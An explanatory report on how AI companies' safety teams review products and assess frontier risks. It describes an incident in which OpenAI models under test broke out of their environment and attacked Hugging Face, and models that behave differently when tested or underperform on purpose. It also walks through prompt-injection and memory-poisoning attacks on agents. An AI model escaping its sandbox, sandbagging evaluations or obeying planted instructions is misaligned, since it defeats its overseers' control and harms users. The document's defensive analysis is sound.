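# Responsible AI and safety teams at large technology companies: mandate, resources and time for review

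## What the teams are and what they are asked to do

Companies that build artificial intelligence employ staff to find and reduce the harms their systems may cause. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon all have such staff, as do two younger firms that specialise in AI, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models). The harms range from the everyday to the catastrophic. A chatbot may give bad medical advice, a hiring tool may mark women down, and a very capable model might help someone make a biological weapon.

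Team names and structures differ between companies, but two kinds of team are common. A responsible-AI team sets the company's rules on fairness, safety, privacy and misuse of AI, and reviews its products or advises on them. A frontier safety team tests the company's most capable models, called frontier models, for severe risks such as loss of human control, cyberattacks or help with biological weapons.

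### A short history

Responsible-AI teams came first. Around 2018, large technology companies began to publish AI principles, short lists of commitments to things like fairness and privacy, and needed people to turn them into instructions for engineers. Google published its AI Principles in 2018. Microsoft commissioned a study of AI's effects on human rights the same year and produced the first version of its Responsible AI Standard, a rulebook for its own product teams, in 2019, according to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Both companies also had ethics teams in this period, whose researchers studied problems such as bias in machine learning. Most AI systems then did one job, so a reviewer could often look at a single model, its training data and its intended use.

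After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its competitors hurried to put generative AI (systems that write text or make images on request) into their own products. Microsoft drew up special requirements for generative AI in 2023. New teams also appeared that year to address what later, more capable models might do. OpenAI announced one of these, Superalignment, in 2023 and closed it in May 2024, according to the technology news site TNW. It closed another team, mission alignment, in February 2026, as Çıtak reported in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (2026). In December 2023 OpenAI issued the first version of its Preparedness Framework and set up a Safety Advisory Group to help its leaders and board with safety decisions. The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a published policy that ties tests of dangerous capabilities to required safeguards.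 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft have all published one.

### Four kinds of team

The two broad groups do four kinds of work, which are easiest to tell apart by what the staff deliver.

A policy office writes rules. Microsoft's is the Office of Responsible AI, and its rulebook is the Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's 2026 report, more than 80 employees from over 30 teams took part in the latest rewrite. One chapter covers AI that Microsoft develops, and another covers other firms' AI applications that Microsoft uses. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only to certain scenarios, such as agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) or chatbots that people use for emotional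 support. Product teams must take measures against human-like behaviour in those chatbots and add protections for young users. The rules reach engineers partly through "champions", colleagues in the product groups who help apply them day to day. The office also gives advice where no rule exists yet. In 2025 it started a program to guide teams working on new capabilities, such as remembering earlier conversations or operating a computer for the user.

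Product reviewers and red teamers produce findings about a particular system. Red teaming means attacking one's own system to find harmful behaviour before others do. Google has a Content Adversarial Red Team, whose members imitate people trying to misuse its products. They completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, covering text, audio, images, video and agents, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations that year. Reviewers check whether the product team has dealt with the risks already on a list, while red teamers look for failures that nobody thought to list. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves little, since the next attacker may try something else.

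Frontier safety teams also produce test results, but they look for far larger harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The company's separate framework for complying with Californian and European law has a lower bar, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Bad medical advice to one user would be a matter for product reviewers. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included developing threat models (step-by-step accounts of how a capability could lead to a disaster), running capability tests and setting risk thresholds.

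A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development. In September 2026 the company concluded that Astra had become its first model to reach Critical, in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

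Who does this testing at OpenAI was disputed in 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied this and told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The work continues on either account, so it still serves as an example of the type.

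Long-term safety researchers produce papers, testing methods and ways of training AI. In April 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published an approach to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) safely. AGI means roughly AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. They assumed that highly capable AI could arrive by 2030 and examined both deliberate misuse and systems that deceive their own users. A paper like this isn't tied to a product launch, and nobody has to act on it. It can have influence later if engineers adopt a method from it or a policy office writes a rule because of it.

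In practice these jobs overlap. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI writes rules and also reviews individual products whose use could injure people, restrict their human rights or affect their legal status and life chances. A frontier safety team may have to do research to develop a test before it can run it.

### Advising, reviewing and approving

None of the four products described so far authorizes a release. Companies often call their safety work "oversight" or "governance", terms that can cover three different powers.

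A team that advises gives an opinion that the person in charge may reject. A team that reviews examines evidence about a system, usually against a written rule, and reports whether the system is good enough. A team that approves decides whether a release can go ahead. A company that requires this approval has a release gate, a point in development that a system may pass only when a named person or committee approves. A reviewer without the power to approve can still hold up a launch if executives are unwilling to overrule an unfavorable report.

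OpenAI has set out the division between advising and deciding more plainly than most companies. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a more limited launch. Its recommendations go to the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, who makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. That person also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying it.

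The Safety Advisory Group reviews releases and advises on them, and the chief executive approves them. The group does not approve releases itself, though it does approve the threat models that determine what the testers look for. The board of directors may reverse the chief executive's decision. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) also stated that the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until the company has resolved safety concerns.

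Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, a committee, approves the release of models. Google says that central risk experts and several other forums review applications built on those models. The AGI Futures Council includes senior managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its members outrank almost everyone in the Launch Review forum, but its role is to offer "perspectives and recommendations" on long-term questions rather than to approve launches.

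From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft's staff submitted nearly 2,500 generative AI cases for review before release, in Microsoft's words "to receive guidance from experts". The figure is good evidence that review is routine there, but it does not show how often a reviewer's objection changed or stopped a product.

### The path to release

Every company divides the life of an AI system differently. OpenAI (2025) describes four stages in an overview of its work on user safety, from design and early training to monitoring after release. Microsoft takes the headings "govern, map, measure, manage" from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and adds one for release. Five steps cover most of what these schemes have in common.

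1. Plan. The product team decides what to build and who will use it, and lists what could go wrong. This is where the policy office enters, because its rules determine which checks the team will face later. For MAI-Image-1, a Microsoft model that makes pictures from written descriptions, the developers listed explicit violence, nudity and child safety as the main risks. For a frontier model, the frontier safety team contributes its threat models.

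2. Build. Engineers train the model and add safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests. Long-term safety researchers have their most direct effect here, through training methods that make a model more honest or less inclined to cheat on its tasks. The frontier safety team may also have work to do before training ends, since a model can become dangerous to the company's own systems, or to other people's, while it is still in the laboratory.

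3. Test. Red teamers attack the system, the frontier safety team measures dangerous capabilities, and reviewers compare the results with the rules. At OpenAI the testers' evidence goes into a Capabilities Report, and a Safeguards Report sets out how severe harm could still come about, what stands in the way and how much risk remains. Companies publish some of this material in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a model and reports how the company tested it and what it found.

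4. Approve. The person or committee with the power of approval reads the evidence and the advice, and then decides. The safety teams have usually done their part by now, unless the decision-maker sends the system back to them. The whole set of checks that a model, product or feature must go through before people outside the company can use it is its pre-release review.

5. Monitor. After release, staff watch for misuse and respond to incidents. Google's monitors combine automated systems with human reviewers, and they also look at user feedback and social media. Microsoft wrote response plans for 13 kinds of AI incident in 2025. Red teamers may return to test a fix, and the policy office may change a rule because of what went wrong.

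The steps do not always come in this order. On 7 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models under test had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In response to both events, OpenAI paused one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also extended its monitoring to more of the training process. If an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and the staff on call cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.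 These staff can therefore stop work at the build step, well before anyone asks the chief executive to approve a release.

A system also goes through review more than once. Microsoft's next image model, MAI-Image-2, went through checks as a model. Microsoft then built it into Bing Image Creator, a consumer product, and offered it to business customers for their own applications. Each use has different users and can go wrong in different ways, so a product may need a separate review even when the model inside it has passed its tests.

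## How a product or model is reviewed before release

A Microsoft team that wants to release an AI feature first answers a few factual questions. Software uses the answers to assign the feature a risk level and a matching list of requirements. The team then tests the feature, adds safeguards and shows the results to colleagues who assess them. Microsoft describes this process in its 2026 transparency report under five headings: Govern, Map, Measure, Manage and Release.

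### From the first questions to release

"Govern" covers the rules, set out in the Responsible AI Standard, and the people responsible for them. A Responsible AI Council oversees the whole program. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council, and its members are corporate vice presidents from every area of the business. The council meets four times a year and can't review thousands of releases one by one, so people below it must be making most of the decisions about particular products.

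"Map" means working out what could go wrong. The Standard first requires a team to "know" its technology by establishing whether it is building a model, a platform service (which customers use to build their own AI) or a finished application, and whether any capability or use calls for extra checks. For this purpose, Microsoft keeps a central catalog of dozens of risks, including security, privacy and psychological harm.

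In the past year, Microsoft revised the opening questions in this step so that employees with no expertise in AI risk could get a first idea of how risky their feature is. The process is weak here because everything afterwards depends on the product team's own description of its feature. A team that doesn't realize its feature could affect someone's access to medical care may answer honestly and still get too few requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks on these classifications but does not report how many they have corrected.

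Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI also runs a Sensitive Uses review for some systems. Teams must notify the office if a system's foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life chances, cause injury, or limit human rights, according to Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary disclosure on the OECD's website. Microsoft's examples are a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare, a safety alert system in a factory, and image recognition in public places, which could limit the right to assemble.

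Copilot Health went through this review. It is a part of Microsoft's Copilot assistant where people can ask medical questions and add their own health records. The product team and the Office of Responsible AI worried that it might give answers without a credible medical source, or miss something the user had left out. For example, someone who asks about calf pain may not think to mention a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot. So the team designed Copilot Health to ask follow-up questions. More than 250 clinicians and some members of the public tried it before Microsoft released it to a limited group of American adults in May 2026.

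In the "Measure" step, the product team runs basic tests itself. Central teams run additional tests on the more capable general-purpose models, generative AI and Sensitive Uses cases. The AI Red Team attacks the system by hand and with software, while other staff run standard sets of prompts and score the answers. Over the past year, Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in severe dangers such as biological and cyber weapons.

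Microsoft's own researchers have identified significant flaws in common ways of scoring red-team attacks and in having one AI model grade another. Other Microsoft researchers found that models built for step-by-step reasoning behave differently when they detect a test. These models were more likely to comply with a harmful request if the prompt presented it as hypothetical or free of consequences, so an artificial test may overstate a danger as well as miss one.

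"Manage" means reducing the risks found in testing. A team may add filters, limit what the system can reach, or write clearer instructions for customers. It then tests again, so in practice Measure and Manage alternate until the results are good enough.

At the Release step, Microsoft's "assessment teams" review the test results and safeguards. Microsoft does not name in its report the person or committee that gives final approval for a product, or explain who decides when the product team and the assessors disagree.

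### A worked example: MAI-Image

Microsoft's fullest published account of this process covers its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. The first came out in the fall of 2025. Its developers began by filtering harmful material, such as explicit violence and sexual abuse of children, out of the training data. A model trained on few such images is less likely to learn to make realistic ones.

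They then tested the model in five rounds, as Microsoft describes:

1. They ran it with no safety filters at all. Like nearly all image generators in that state, it produced some harmful pictures, especially in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards.

2. They switched on classifiers, AI programs that sort content into allowed and disallowed, to check both the user's request and the finished picture. These caught most of the problems but left some unusual cases.

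3. They tried their own collection of hostile prompts with the filters on. A small number of pictures needed a closer look, most of them mild or ambiguous, and the team added more detectors.

4. They repeated the exercise on a public benchmark. The improved filters blocked more pictures, and the ones that still got through were hard to classify.

5. They looked at child safety separately and found that the model could add children to a picture when the user had not asked for any. A request for "people jumping on a trampoline" might do it. The team made the filters more sensitive. They then blocked some harmless pictures too, a cost the team accepted because of the subject.

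Microsoft's MAI-Image-2, released in spring 2026, used the same basic safeguards. Staff manually reviewed more than 2,000 of its images and found a very small number that might be harmful, such as a fully clothed child crying while holding a toy. The safety system blocked all sexualized images of children. Based on these results, Microsoft rated the risk as low and kept the existing safeguards.

A sample of 2,000 can rule out common failures but not rare ones. If a team checks 2,000 randomly chosen pictures and finds nothing wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, or 1,500 in every million, by the usual 95% statistical bound. The sample also came from private benchmarking, and the public may ask for quite different pictures.

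The model then went through more checks wherever Microsoft offered it. Before putting it on Foundry, the platform where customers build their own AI applications, the team ran central tests and tightened the filters on pictures of children. In Bing Image Creator, Microsoft added instructions that steer the model away from risky content and an automated system that evaluates each finished picture.

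The case study clearly describes what the testers did and which safeguards they changed as a result, but it is much vaguer about how well the safeguards worked. Microsoft uses phrases like "strong baseline performance" and gives no failure rate before or after any of the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each round of testing achieved.

### After release

Microsoft's security response center handles reports, many from outside researchers, of problems in released products. In 2025 it received more than 11,000 submissions about AI, and more than 600 became full safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 28% of those cases as "not a vulnerability". Another 21% involved information disclosure and 13% harm that an AI system had caused.

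Outside researchers reported a flaw in Copilot that earlier checks had missed. An attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving an entry in the audit log, the central record that companies rely on to see who has accessed what. Microsoft fixed the flaw and searched over 90 million entries in a second, more detailed set of logs, without which it could not have checked what had happened. It found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw to harm customers.

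Microsoft often releases a product in stages, which limits the number of people an undiscovered fault can hurt. Its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 went first to a few selected customers and then, in August 2026, to the public as a preview. A staged release also makes the first users part of the test, so review before release overlaps with monitoring after it.

### How much review takes place

Microsoft and Google both publish some figures for this work:

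| Company | Activity | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Reviews of generative AI products and features | July 2025 to June 2026 | Nearly 2,500 |
| Microsoft | Sensitive Uses reviews | July 2025 to June 2026 | More than 450 |
| Microsoft | AI Red Team operations | 2025 | More than 100 |
| Google | Content red-team exercises | 2025 | More than 350 |

Microsoft is conducting more reviews. The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, and nearly a quarter of them arrived in the latest twelve months. The AI Red Team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the technology news site DIGIT, so its total number of operations rose by about half that year.

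More than 30% of the latest cases in Microsoft's Sensitive Uses review involved agents or similar systems. Nearly 30% were custom systems for particular customers, and about a fifth of these were for healthcare and life sciences. The review therefore covers a good deal of work that never becomes a public product.

In its account of the Release step, Microsoft does not report how many products reviewers rejected or delayed, how many hours a review took, or how many people did the reviews. It does give numbers for other parts of the program, such as the more than 3,000 engineers who attended workshops on the risks of agents. Every system in its published case studies was later released.

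A count of refusals would be useful but hard to interpret. Few refusals could mean that reviewers are too lenient, that product teams prepare well, or that reviewers get involved early and fix problems before a formal decision, as Microsoft says it aims to do. Outsiders would learn more from the number of reviews that led to a change, a delay or a narrower release, but Microsoft publishes neither figure.

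### Google's launch forums

Google also reviews models separately from the applications built on them. Its Launch Review forum approves the models, while risk experts and other forums review the applications. Google is clearer than Microsoft about who approves a model, but discloses less about how much work the reviewers do. Its February 2026 report doesn't give the number of application launches, describing them only as "many".

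Google's main example is Gemini 3, a general-purpose model. Staff tested it against the company's content rules and its capability thresholds for severe risks. Google also gave the UK government's AI Security Institute early access to the model and got assessments from independent firms including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. Google says the tests showed that Gemini 3 was less likely to flatter users, harder to manipulate with hidden instructions and better protected against use in cyberattacks. The company published a separate report on the severe risks, with its reasons for deciding that the model was safe to release.

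After launch approval, Google expands access to some models and products country by country to leave time for safety work in different languages and regions. In Microsoft's examples, releases are staged by type of customer instead.

The red-team totals in the table cannot be used to compare how much Google and Microsoft test, because neither company explains how large an "exercise" or an "operation" is. The teams also have different jobs. Google's total is for its Content Adversarial Red Team, which covers areas such as child safety, while Microsoft's AI Red Team concentrates on new technologies whose failure could do serious damage. Google has a separate Novel AI Testing team for its newest kinds of system, including advanced agents.

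### Why agents are harder to review

Reviewers can judge a chatbot largely by what it writes. An agent also takes actions, such as sending email or changing files, and the damage it can do depends on its tools, permissions and memory. All of these can change after the review. For example, a customer who builds an agent on Microsoft's platform may connect it to company databases that Microsoft's reviewers have never seen. Even with the same tool and permission, an action may be safe or dangerous depending on what the agent has just read.

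Agents are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document and the model treats them as legitimate. The model might then leak the user's data or take actions with the user's login (Microsoft, 2025).

Copilot Cowork shows how Microsoft reviews a product with this weakness. It is an agent that carries out office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings, in a customer's Microsoft 365 account. Microsoft gave it a Sensitive Uses review because of its ability to act, although none of the three published criteria mentions agents. The Sensitive Uses team and the AI Red Team identified jailbreaks, indirect prompt injection, harmful content and inaccuracy as the main risks. The developers wrote tests for each and added several safeguards:

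- Cowork asks the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request.
- It can reach only what the user can already reach.
- It warns the user when it suspects that outside material contains hidden instructions.
- It refuses to rate the performance of individual employees.

The first two safeguards have limits. A user might give broad permission before Cowork has read the document that contains the attack. An agent limited to a senior manager's permissions can still access a great deal. Microsoft reports that tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the main risks, but does not say what it compared Cowork with. It released the agent to customers in an early-access program in late March 2026 and made it generally available in June.

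Web browsing is riskier still, because anyone can write a web page. For Browse with Copilot, a feature that carries out tasks in the Edge browser, the developers assumed that any outside source might contain unsafe instructions, according to Microsoft's *Considerations for safe agentic browsing* (2025). They looked for signs that the model was doing something the user had not asked for, and limited the sensitive data and actions available to it. In Google's Chrome browser, a second AI model checks each action the agent proposes and can block it, and the user has to confirm payments, social media posts and the use of passwords. Both companies designed their products to limit the damage when an attack succeeds, rather than relying on having found every attack before release.

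Google has also built a private imitation of the internet, with realistic attacks, for testing agents. It cites safety and legal reasons for not running these tests on the real web, where an agent that went wrong could affect people outside the company. But testers can include only the sites and attacks they know about.

Memory also makes assistants harder to test, because an attack can begin long before it has any visible effect. In a hypothetical case from Microsoft, a user opens a shared document containing hidden instructions. The assistant reads it and does nothing unusual. Days later, an ordinary message in another conversation triggers the instructions. The assistant changes its memory, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. A tester who stopped after the first conversation would have missed the attack.

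Security specialists call this memory poisoning. Microsoft notes that the assistant treats the planted instructions as the user's own preferences, so they can keep affecting its answers. Microsoft based its example on problems that three outside researchers, Johann Rehberger, Håkon Måløy and Gal Zror, had reported. According to Microsoft's *Principles and approach*, the memory feature in Microsoft 365 Copilot went through Sensitive Uses review. Its defenses now include filters that remove suspicious instructions before the assistant saves anything and a log that records when a memory changes.

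Microsoft gives conflicting accounts of whether retention rules cover Copilot's memory. It says in its security article that memories follow the same retention rules as email, chats and documents, but it says in its guide for administrators that these rules do not apply to them. If the guide is right, a company that deletes its chats after three months would not delete the memories that Copilot formed from them. The pages may describe the feature at different times, but the difference affects how long a poisoned memory could survive.

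### The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft updated the Standard in 2022, added requirements for generative AI in 2023, and added guidance in 2024 and 2025 on memory, agents and AI that operates a computer. In the past year it reorganized all of this into the present general and scenario-specific requirements. The rules for agents are scenario-specific, so Microsoft can now change them without rewriting the rest.

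The new Standard is also closer to Microsoft's security rules, which treat an agent much like an employee with a company account. Each agent should have its own identity, limited access, a log of what it does and a reliable way to shut it down. Microsoft says in *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) that it has to look beyond the individual model to how models, tools, data and people affect one another. It wants staff and customers to be able to test an agent beforehand, and also to watch it at work and intervene. Some of those tests can also run automatically on agents already in use.

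A new chapter applies when Microsoft uses another company's AI application internally or on its own websites. The team first checks whether the use is sensitive or restricted. Sensitive uses go to review, and restricted uses cannot go ahead. For everything else, the team assesses the risks, records any that remain and explains why it is proceeding despite them. It also has to plan for incidents, and the people in charge of the system need a way to override or halt it.

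These changes move part of the safety work from Microsoft's reviewers to its customers. The customer's administrator decides what an agent may do, and the user approves its sensitive actions. They know more than Microsoft about how they use the agent, but they may have less time and expertise to spot an attack. Someone who gets dozens of approval requests a day may also stop reading them carefully. Microsoft tells its product teams what to do if new risks emerge as a system's capabilities grow, but it has not published how large a change to an agent's tools, permissions or memory would require another review.

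## How teams analyse the risks of future systems

A reviewer can try out a new Copilot feature and see what goes wrong. But frontier safety teams often have to judge a harm that nobody has yet caused with AI, from a model still in training, so they have no incidents to count. Instead they imagine a disaster, work out what abilities a model would need to cause it, and test for those abilities.

Developers' safety frameworks set out how they analyse the risks of future systems. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these frameworks, including Microsoft's, Meta's and Amazon's, and lists capability thresholds first among the parts they share. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, describes the steps in enough detail for a reader to follow them in order.

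### From an imagined disaster to a safeguard

The team first writes a threat model. Someone planning an attack with a biological weapon, for instance, would have to choose an agent, obtain it, produce it and spread it, and could fail at any of these stages. An AI model that can explain why a laboratory procedure failed might remove an obstacle, whereas one that only summarizes textbooks does little to help. Google DeepMind looks for the main foreseeable routes to severe harm, and then for the smallest set of capabilities that a model would need to make them possible.

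Companies disagree about which harms belong in a framework. OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and left it to its usage rules and misuse investigations. Google DeepMind's framework includes "harmful manipulation", though the company calls the threshold exploratory. OpenAI also lists dangers for which it is still developing threat models and tests, including models that copy themselves without human help and models that underperform on purpose.

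Next the team decides how much of a capability is too much. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold when the help it gives people with low to medium resources would result in additional expected harm on a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so help people could already get from a search engine doesn't count. Google calls this kind of threshold a Critical Capability Level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which are lower and cover significant but not severe harm.

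A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and the Critical threshold if it could open new ones. In biology and chemistry, a High model could help someone with basic technical training create a known threat, while a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

Google DeepMind sets thresholds for AI research because, although a model that speeds up this research harms nobody directly, faster progress could leave society less able to manage all the other risks. Its "acceleration" threshold applies once the use of a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Its "automation" threshold applies to a model that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost.

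The team then builds tests, which Google DeepMind calls early warning evaluations. Testers try to give the model the tools and computing time a real user might, since a model that fails alone may succeed with a code editor and several hours to work. Google DeepMind assumes that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous capability than its own testers do. It makes an exception for AI research capabilities, because it doesn't expect any other group to work harder at drawing those out than Google does. For these, it can also look at how much its models are speeding up its own staff.

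Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. The threshold is meant to identify models that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches the threshold, staff estimate how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response plan, which usually means more safeguards. They can also move the threshold if they judge the risk acceptable and the critical level still distant.

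Google DeepMind requires a full risk assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company, although it can make an exception for small private releases. After later rounds of training, staff check whether the new version is materially more capable. They repeat the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine the original case for accepting the risk.

A model that crosses a threshold needs both security and deployment safeguards. Security safeguards protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can remove the model's built-in protections. Google DeepMind bases its security levels on a scale from RAND, a research institute. Google DeepMind recommends level 2+ for models that cross its weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, level 3 for research acceleration and level 4 for research automation. It argues against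 a higher level for cyber, partly because defenders can also use AI and tight security slows innovation. Deployment safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, checking users' identities and closing accounts.

Finally, staff estimate how much risk remains. For a critical level, they must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal governance body then decides whether the release can go ahead.

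Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, follows a similar order but has a different schedule for testing:

| Framework | Risk areas | Thresholds | When tests are repeated | What crossing a threshold requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical levels, plus lower tracked levels for weapons and misalignment | When a later version is materially more capable and the old safety argument may no longer hold | Adequate security; safeguards and internal approval before external release; a safety case at critical levels |
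| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | When a new or changed release could plausibly reach a threshold | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy | Low, medium, high and critical risk | At least every six months | Further review and safeguards at high or critical; a pause if Microsoft cannot reduce the risk enough |

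Testing at fixed intervals, as Microsoft does, can catch dangers that arise when the tools around a model improve but the model itself stays the same. Google DeepMind relies more on someone noticing that the model has changed, though it may test more often when progress is fast, and it also looks at incidents after release.

### How Google assessed its Gemini models

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research. It also takes an exploratory look at misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

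The closest result was in cybersecurity, where Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better at cyber tasks. According to ConductAtlas' annotated copy of Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, the newer model also reached the alert threshold but did not give attackers enough help to reach the critical level. Google kept its existing cyber safeguards and released the model.

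Under the current framework, a model below every critical level is acceptable to release because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Both Gemini models were therefore safe enough only if Google's staff were right about the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Passing the alert threshold doesn't show how close a model is to the critical level, so once two models in a row have passed it, the second stronger than the first, staff need harder tests to measure the remaining gap.

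Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses a newer model and is much longer, at more than 90 pages. It includes threat models, threshold assessments and outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. For weapons, staff also considered whether the model could tell it was being tested and might be underperforming on purpose. Separate chapters cover how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and whether the model cheats on tasks or exceeds its instructions.

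Google DeepMind reports that Argon did not significantly accelerate the AI research process as a whole, and that it automated some parts of the work while people stayed involved. These findings correspond closely to the two research thresholds. If a model halves coding time, and coding is a quarter of a project, the project gets only an eighth shorter. Staff could therefore see large gains in one task while the overall pace of progress hardly changed.

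That result left open how widely to release the model. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google at first withheld Argon from the general public.

### What a failed test can miss

A model may fail a dangerous task because it can't do it, or because the testers prompted it poorly, gave it the wrong tools or stopped too early. If a model finds a working attack in 5% of its attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has a 92% chance of at least one success. Testers can also repeat the task, but they have many tasks to cover, while an attacker may care about only one.

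Tests can also become too easy. In June 2026, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, including some in AI research. METR wanted a quick upper limit on what the model could do, but Mythos 5 did too well for METR to set one. It solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested before could solve.

METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the model's mistakes. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. Its results also fitted the recent trend in capabilities, and Anthropic supplied a little more evidence for the same conclusion. This evidence reasonably supports the conclusion, but it is weaker than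 seeing a model fail a task it would need to master before becoming dangerous.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best task-based tests of automated research are saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the tests to distinguish a capable model from a more capable one.

### How much the thresholds leave to judgment

Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Its staff have to decide when AI progress has accelerated "substantially" and how much expected harm counts as severe. In cybersecurity, even a precise threshold would go out of date. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes clear thresholds as inherently difficult to set because people keep finding new weaknesses and repairing old ones.

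Google DeepMind can also take competitors into account. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. That may well be true of a single release, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Outside critics have focused on who makes these judgments. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a Substack commentary, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security but finds the governance section thin and objects that Google still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability. The framework requires "the appropriate governance function" to accept the remaining risk but doesn't say which body that is.

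*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that OpenAI committed itself to little because it did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. The critique also points out that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. The question became practical in August 2026, sixteen months after OpenAI issued that version.

OpenAI acted on Astra before it had proof of Critical capability. Its warning in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was based on a few days of internal tests and on expert assessments, which had left the company unable to rule that capability out. A company that acts on this basis will sometimes slow down unnecessarily, but waiting for proof may mean finding out about a danger too late, especially if the tests are missing things. Google DeepMind likewise places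 a model at its tracked level for misalignment when staff can't rule out that the model could evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control.

### Models used inside the company

Pre-release review can come too late for a model that a company's own staff already use. Google DeepMind's rules depend on the type of risk. For weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the company requires deployment safeguards only before an external release, because it considers background checks and access limits enough to stop employees from misusing the model.

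For AI research and misalignment, Google's rules extend to "high-risk" internal uses, such as having a model build security systems or automate AI research. They don't require deployment safeguards for further development, so Google can keep training a model that has crossed one of these thresholds if it considers the weights secure enough. OpenAI's framework is stricter here, at least for Critical models, which need safeguards during development.

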